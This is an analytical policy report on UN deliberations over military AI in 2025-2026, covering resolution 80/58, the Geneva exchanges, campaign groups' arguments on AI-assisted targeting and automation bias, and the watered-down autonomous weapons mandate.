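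Like the ICRC, all four respondents want military AI to comply with existing international law. They differ mainly over what to add. The African Commission emphasises law the most. It warns that poorer regions will suffer without a "robust and effective legal regime", but does not say whether that requires a new treaty. GC REAIM wants both binding and non-binding rules. UNIDIR would start with voluntary norms, and Microsoft prefers flexible regulation along with industry codes.

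GC REAIM gives the main reason for caution about treaties, which is that binding regimes are difficult for general-purpose technologies. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that finds tractors in satellite photographs may need only modest changes to find tanks. The commission still sees some room for monitoring and verification based on earlier arms control agreements. It also argues that codes of conduct let states respond quickly as the technology changes. They do, but governments have little recourse beyond protest when another government breaks a voluntary code.

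UNIDIR, GC REAIM and Microsoft did not form their views independently. Microsoft helps fund the UNIDIR programme that produced the institute's reply, and takes part in UNIDIR's round tables on AI, security and ethics. Persi Paoli heads that programme and is also one of GC REAIM's experts. The Netherlands and South Korea, which sponsored the resolution behind the consultation, also fund the programme. The three organisations' shared interest in voluntary norms is therefore weaker evidence than three separate opinions would be.

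### Resolution 80/58 and the Geneva exchanges

Guterres had recommended a dedicated UN process. In autumn 2025 the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a smaller step, a three-day informal exchange of views based on his report, as a Dutch diplomat explained in the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*. The First Committee approved their draft on 6 November. Russia again opposed it, this time joined by the United States, as Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The American delegation argued that deciding the future of AI at the UN would grossly violate national sovereignty, according to Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *AI in the Military Domain*.

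The General Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. According to UNODA, it opened the exchanges to the "full participation" of states, international and regional organisations, the ICRC, academia, civil society and industry. This gave outside groups a larger role than they had in the 2025 report. But the stated purpose was to let states share perspectives. The exchanges would include no negotiations and would formally produce only a factual summary for the First Committee.

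Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the June 2026 meeting in Geneva was the first of its kind under UN auspices. The United States did not attend. Topics included the Maven Smart System, which American forces had used to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year. Campaigners and researchers took part alongside diplomats, and many from both groups warned that faster decisions leave less time for human judgement.

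The options ranged from a legally binding ban on AI in targeting to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure. Participants reached no consensus on these measures but largely agreed that more talks would be useful.

A permanent forum had more support. Just Security reports that most states wanted a new UN process, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several wanted it to focus on topics such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, both in UNIDIR's road map. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept a dialogue if all the major powers took part and decisions required consensus, and it suggested the UN Disarmament Commission. That body could not meet formally in 2026 because of American objections.

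The voting rule may matter as much as the list of topics. A consensus rule might persuade Russia and the United States to take part, because each could block whatever it disliked. Under majority voting, the group could adopt recommendations without them, but then two of the most important military powers might ignore the result. States also had yet to decide what role civil society would have in a working group. The open access of June 2026 applied to those three days and would not automatically carry over to the group.

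### The initiative of October 2026

The UN project in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) is a forum run by UNIDIR, not that working group. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, announced it on 20 October, two days before its planned launch. The forum is part of the Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, which UNIDIR had opened in Geneva on 17 June, the last day of the exchanges.

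The announcement mentions no General Assembly mandate. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute that depends on voluntary contributions, so it can invite people, do research and publish guidelines, but it cannot commit states to anything. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. He said all five major nuclear powers had helped to fund the centre, including the United States, which had boycotted the exchanges in June. A research institute may therefore be able to keep American officials engaged with the subject when a UN negotiation cannot.

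Non-state participants play a much larger role here than in most UN diplomacy. Geiss wanted the forum to bring together people from every relevant sector. UNIDIR also began work on "practical, voluntary guidelines" for companies and planned to consult defence firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors, as well as governments, academics and civil society. This is close to what Microsoft had asked for. Because the company has funded UNIDIR's work, the guidelines will be more credible if they address the questions it left out, such as when a supplier must stop supplying a customer. Another UNIDIR project deals with the misuse of AI by armed groups.

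It is unclear whether the General Assembly decided anything about a working group on military AI in autumn 2026. The vote described in Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* was on a separate resolution. The sponsors of the military AI text had a reason to wait, because the First Committee met in October and the future of the talks on autonomous weapons would not be settled until November.

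Those talks will continue after 128 states agreed on 21 November to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries had backed negotiations on a binding ban, but Russia's opposition led to a weaker agreement. The sponsors of a working group on military AI would have to fit it alongside these talks until 2028, in a disarmament calendar that many delegations already struggle to follow.

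## Campaign groups and academic researchers on AI in targeting and in decisions to go to war

Campaign groups have spent more than a decade pushing for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2025 several of them told the UN that such a treaty would no longer be enough, because armies also use software that proposes targets for a person to approve. The groups largely agree about the danger, but they propose remedies ranging from a ban on all military AI to better training.

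### Two calls for a total ban

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), which has opposed war since 1915, wants states to stop using AI in the military and to work for a worldwide ban. WILPF argues that the technology expands violence instead of limiting it, and that regulation cannot withstand the developers' pursuit of profit and power. It also objects to racial and gender bias, the use of personal data, and the energy and water that data centres consume. It asks engineers to pledge never to build military AI, and banks and pension funds not to invest in it.

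The International Humanitarian Law and Youth Initiative asks for the same ban. In the versions that the United Nations printed, the first four of its five recommendations are in the same order as WILPF's first four and use nearly the same wording. The two groups seem to be making a single proposal, which one may have borrowed from the other or both may have taken from a common draft.

Under a total ban, states would not have to separate acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. But the ban would also cover software that schedules lorry repairs, and the programs the ICRC wants armies to develop to protect civilians. Neither group explains why those should be banned too, or how anyone would check that an army had stopped using them.

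### Vague categories and mass surveillance

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts in fields such as robotics, philosophy and law, concentrates on targeting, starting with the training data. Before a program can look for enemy fighters, somebody has to use digital traces to label people, buildings, vehicles and daily routines with words such as "operative" or "affiliate". Often nobody has defined exactly who belongs to the armed group.

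Under the law of war, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. A man who runs the payroll for an armed group's civil administration is in some sense an affiliate, but he may well be a civilian. If the labels group him with the fighters, the program will flag more people like him. A high test score would not reveal the problem, because it would only show that the program's results matched the labels.

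The traces come from mass surveillance. ICRAC cites Human Rights Watch research, which found that Israeli targeting tools in Gaza rely on systematic surveillance of all Palestinian residents, including data from before the war. According to ICRAC, this changes how an army finds its targets. Soldiers used to recognise a threat by what they could see somebody doing, but armies now search a whole population's data for threats, on the basis of "statistical speculation, suspicion and guilt by association".

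An example with invented numbers, which are not ICRAC's, shows why searching a whole population is risky. Suppose a program screens a city of one million people, of whom 10,000 are fighters and the rest are civilians. It correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the civilians. The resulting list contains 9,000 fighters and 9,900 civilians. Despite the low error rate, more civilians than fighters are flagged because the city has 99 times as many civilians.

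The argument is much weaker for objects, because an army can define a tank by its shape. Intelligence officers sorted people into vague categories long before they had AI, but they could not apply those categories to a million people at once.

ICRAC also disputes the usual justification, that armies need to generate targets faster to gain an advantage over their rivals, who then do the same. It calls this reasoning circular and doubts that faster targeting leads to military success. The reasoning is circular for armies as a whole, but an army that slows down alone may lose the next battle, so ICRAC's point works best as an argument for an agreement between rivals.

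ICRAC's demand is less clear than its reasoning. It says that "insofar as" AI-enabled targeting is shown to violate international law, states must not use AI in targeting. This could mean only that unlawful attacks are prohibited, which is already the law, or that proof of violations in one war would bar states from using AI in targeting anywhere, even against warships at sea. ICRAC does not say who would have to show the violations.

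### When approval is only nominal

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that includes ICRAC, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and further binding rules for other military AI. Like the ICRC, it warns that an army could connect a target-listing program directly to a weapon. It argues that even without that connection, strikes that a person has only nominally approved "do not sit far from" autonomous ones.

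Suppose two armies have the same list of a hundred people. One sends drones to attack everyone on it. The other requires an officer to approve each attack, but she sees only a name and a score and has a few seconds to decide on each. If she approves all hundred, the same people die. Requiring her approval protects people only if she can find out that an entry is wrong and has time to stop the attack.

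The two armies still differ. The officer can refuse, and a court can question her afterwards. Her army can also help by giving her more time and information, which would make no difference with a weapon that leaves her out. So this is a good argument for strict rules on approval, but it does not make the two technologies the same. The coalition seems to accept this, since it says states would have to adapt the rules for autonomous weapons before extending them to other tools.

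Campaigners also object to what they call digital dehumanisation, which means reducing people to data and then using the data to make decisions that harm them. This objection would apply even to software that never made a mistake. The coalition says that automated killing threatens human dignity and the presumption of innocence and ignores the target's circumstances. But the presumption of innocence is a principle of criminal law, and in war soldiers may attack enemy combatants because of their status, without a hearing. That part of the objection is stronger in policing, or where an army is unsure who is a combatant, than on a conventional front line.

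The coalition's youth network, whose members are under 30, asks for the most detailed treaty. The treaty would limit how independently a system may select and attack targets, require armies to document their algorithms and tests, and create independent bodies to carry out regular audits. The network also wants to ban targeting by facial recognition, which it says is unreliable, especially for people who are not white men. It does not explain why an army would let auditors see its targeting software.

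Peace Movement Aotearoa and the coalition's New Zealand campaign want one instrument that covers everything from target lists to autonomous weapons and also binds police, border guards and prisons. They would start by prohibiting attacks on people by "any system utilising digital code and/or sensors". Taken literally, this would cover many guided missiles that a person aims and fires, so negotiators would need narrower wording. The groups also regard "responsible AI in the military domain" as an oxymoron and say some states promote the idea to undermine a treaty. The InterAgency Institute, a think tank, wants red lines for decision-support systems too, and adds that older data-sorting methods without AI can cause the same problems.

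### What the groups reported about Gaza

The campaigners rely mainly on evidence from Gaza that others collected. Stop Killer Robots cites a *+972 Magazine* article on the Lavender software and a Human Rights Watch explainer. It says that, according to those reports, people approved the software's suggestions in vast numbers, at high speed and with minimal scrutiny, and that this contributed directly to massive harm to civilians.

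The International Humanitarian Law and Youth Initiative describes four tools. One tracks mobile phones to monitor whether people have left an area. Another generates lists of buildings to attack, and a third rates people by how strongly the army suspects them of belonging to an armed group. The last estimates where a target is, so that the army can time its strike. The initiative warns that phone data are too imprecise for this, particularly in a war, when people often change phones or numbers.

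The Israeli military has denied using AI to identify militants. It says its systems assist analysts, who must check each target themselves. The *+972* article relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, so outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. Project Ploughshares says it remains unknown how officers reach their decisions, how often they reject a recommendation, and whether they understand how the software arrived at it. The rejection rate would be especially useful for judging whether "rubber stamp" is a fair description. It would be a poor one if analysts rejected a third of the nominations. A rate near zero would fit it well, unless earlier checks had already removed the bad nominations.

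The submissions also do not show how many deaths resulted from the software. Rules that accept many civilian deaths could be another cause of a high death toll. Even then, software could raise the toll by supplying more targets than people could have found.

Some of the evidence is poor. The youth initiative says that a small drone shot a Palestinian woman in the head while she was carrying a white flag, and presents her death as an example of unregulated technology. But the newspaper headline in its footnote says that a sniper killed her, and nothing in the account suggests that AI selected her as a target.

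Gaza dominates the submissions partly because so little is publicly known about the use of AI in other wars. In a joint reply, four universities and institutes mention reported uses by Ukraine, by Russia, and by the United States against the Houthis in Yemen. Stop Killer Robots says that many other states are developing or using such systems, but that there are few reports on how they are used, under what limits or with what effects.

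### Norms and inquiry first

Project Ploughshares wants clear norms, regulations and training that counteract automation bias. It also wants export controls and impact assessments for civilian technology that armies could repurpose, but it does not ask for a ban. Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation, stresses human dignity and warns that a failure to regulate military AI would also affect policing, housing and health care.

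The Italian scientists' union for disarmament, USPID, wants an inquiry into which military uses of AI are dangerous, after which states would consider regulating or prohibiting them. Its most original argument is that checking an AI system's warnings of nuclear attack would use up the time the system was meant to save. Supporters of AI in nuclear early warning expect it to make fewer errors and, by working faster, to give leaders more time to decide. USPID argues that machine learning is probabilistic, so nobody can rule out a false alarm. Because a single false alarm could start a nuclear war, officers would have to verify every warning. This would take time, especially because the program's reasoning is opaque and its developers must rely mostly on simulated attacks.

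If, for example, the software detects a launch three minutes sooner than the old system but officers need five extra minutes to confirm it, they lose two minutes. Whether AI gives them more time depends on these two figures, and USPID estimates neither. Officers already have to verify warnings from radar and satellites, so only the additional checking is a delay caused by AI. Leaders might also skip the checking under pressure, which would save time but risk acting on a false warning.

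USPID adds that speed can itself cause automation bias. People who must keep up with a machine may defer to it even when it is working properly.

### How software shapes a human decision

AutoNorms, the research project at the University of Southern Denmark, thinks people in the debate expect the wrong thing of the person who approves a target. By its definition, people exercise agency when they understand what a system does, deliberate and decide in time, and act so that someone is responsible. AutoNorms argues that people share agency with decision-support systems, and that how much is left to the people varies with the situation.

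A program that recommends one course of action can narrow the options a commander considers. Anchoring bias, the tendency to stick close to the first figure or suggestion one hears, makes the commander less likely to take other options seriously. Armies also use these programs in networks, so an analyst may check each output carefully and still have little influence on the overall result.

AutoNorms warns that people who share decisions with software may feel less morally responsible for them, but it still wants the law to hold those people responsible. These views are consistent, but legal responsibility could be unfair to an officer whom the army has left unable to exercise judgement. AutoNorms offers no way to measure how much agency a person has. It proposes that states record problematic practices as well as good ones, and that practical standards be developed from the bottom up as well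 as by governments.

In their joint reply, Queen Mary University of London, the Asser Institute, the University of Southern Denmark and Utrecht University examine where in an operation this influence occurs. They use the joint targeting cycle, a six-phase process that the United States and NATO follow in similar forms. They say that AI tools are entering several of the phases, and name three. The last column gives an invented example for each of the three.

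| Phase | What the army does | How software might shape it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives | Sets the goals of the campaign | – |
| 2. Target development | Identifies, checks and ranks targets | Puts one building at the top of the list |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Compares ways of striking | Predicts low civilian harm from one type of bomb |
| 4. Force assignment | Allocates aircraft, artillery or other means | – |
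| 5. Execution | Carries out the attack within the law | Reports that nothing has changed at the site |
| 6. Assessment | Judges the result and adjusts | – |

An officer who approves the strike in phase 5 can reject the building on the screen. But the ranking in phase 2 has already influenced which buildings analysts examined, and the forecast in phase 3 has influenced which bombs they compared. The officer may also have no way to tell what the software left out. The people expected to catch the software's errors are working with information it has filtered, so the group rejects the common assumption that errors in decision-support software are not critical because people will catch them.

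The group says that human control is "frequently superficial", but its reply gives no figures for how often this happens. The reply mainly cites legal and political analysis, much of it by the group's own members. ICRAC and the youth network both cite an article by Marta Bo and Jessica Dorsey, whose work the joint reply also relies on. The University of Southern Denmark is also behind AutoNorms. The argument about the targeting cycle is persuasive in itself, but the number of submissions that repeat it is weak evidence of how often officers fail to catch errors.

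### AI in the decision to go to war

In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine presents the recommendations of an Australian National University project on decisions to go to war, which the Australian defence department funded. AI could influence these decisions by triggering automated self-defence or by advising leaders as they deliberate. Erskine and Miller (2026), in their introduction to a special journal issue on the subject, say they mean existing technologies.

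The project describes four "complications". The first is that machines may displace human judgement, which could upset nuclear deterrence and make a crisis escalate unintentionally. The project's advice, which bears directly on USPID's concern, is to restrict what governments do with AI-assisted warnings and to favour tasks such as calculating how to evade an incoming attack. The project also says AI might help leaders recognise that a rival is acting out of fear and that their own actions contributed to that fear.

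Automation bias is the second complication. Leaders who routinely accept a program's output may stop using their own expertise and eventually lose it. The project therefore calls for an "expert-in-the-loop", a senior specialist who has a core role in the decision and is regularly trained and assessed. This is a stricter requirement than a human in the loop, who could be unqualified.

The project surveyed military trust in AI for strategic decisions. Its summary in the UN report omits the number of respondents and the results. Its stated lesson is that soldiers' trust "is not a forgone conclusion". Trust has several dimensions, and uncertainty and lack of education complicate it further. This is a problem for the simpler warnings about people rubber-stamping AI output, because soldiers who distrust a program may ignore it even when it is right. The campaign groups and universities have good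 reasons to expect automation bias, but none of their printed replies measures how strong it is among trained officers.

The third complication is that opaque software threatens a war's legitimacy, even when its output is right, because the government may be unable to explain to its parliament or to other states why it attacked. The project doubts that explaining the algorithm technically would solve this, because knowing how a program reached its output does not settle who is accountable for the decision.

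Finally, AI may change the organisations that use it. The project draws attention to "integrators", the people who fit a developer's product into the existing systems of a ministry or army. They are missing from most discussions. The project also proposes state "AI departments" with technical, political and ethical expertise, which would advise on decisions to use force and help keep people responsible for them.

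Some of the project's recommendations are in tension. It recommends prohibiting the automation of decisions to resort to force, but also recommends that leaders set legal standards for when autonomous systems may use force. Automated defence against a cyberattack or missile would be a hard case, because a response within seconds might also be the first act of a war. The project did not resolve this tension, perhaps because its contributors came from many disciplines.

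### The autonomous weapons treaty after Geneva

Of the campaigners' demands, the treaty on autonomous weapons is still the furthest advanced. An expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had worked on a draft text. During the group's March 2026 session, the number of states willing to start negotiations on it rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF. By August, these states included 66 parties to the convention (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

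Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the November review conference launch negotiations. Under the convention's consensus rule, any one state could block the negotiations. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the text through the last days of the meeting. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account is partisan, but it is also unusually precise.

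A clear majority supported the original proposal, a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening its main parts were in square brackets, which mark disagreement between delegations. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, which few delegates could explain. To win over Russia and the United States, the majority then accepted an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they had been removed by 3:30.

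States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". They have until 2028, and it is not yet clear whether the instrument will be legally binding. Guterres had hoped for a legally binding deal by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

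Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must now pursue them outside the convention. Without a consensus rule, they could finish a treaty despite Russian and American objections, but it would not bind either country unless that country joined. The Geneva mandate also covers only autonomous weapons, so even if it produces a binding protocol in 2028, an army could still use software to draw up lists of people to attack, provided that somebody approves each name.
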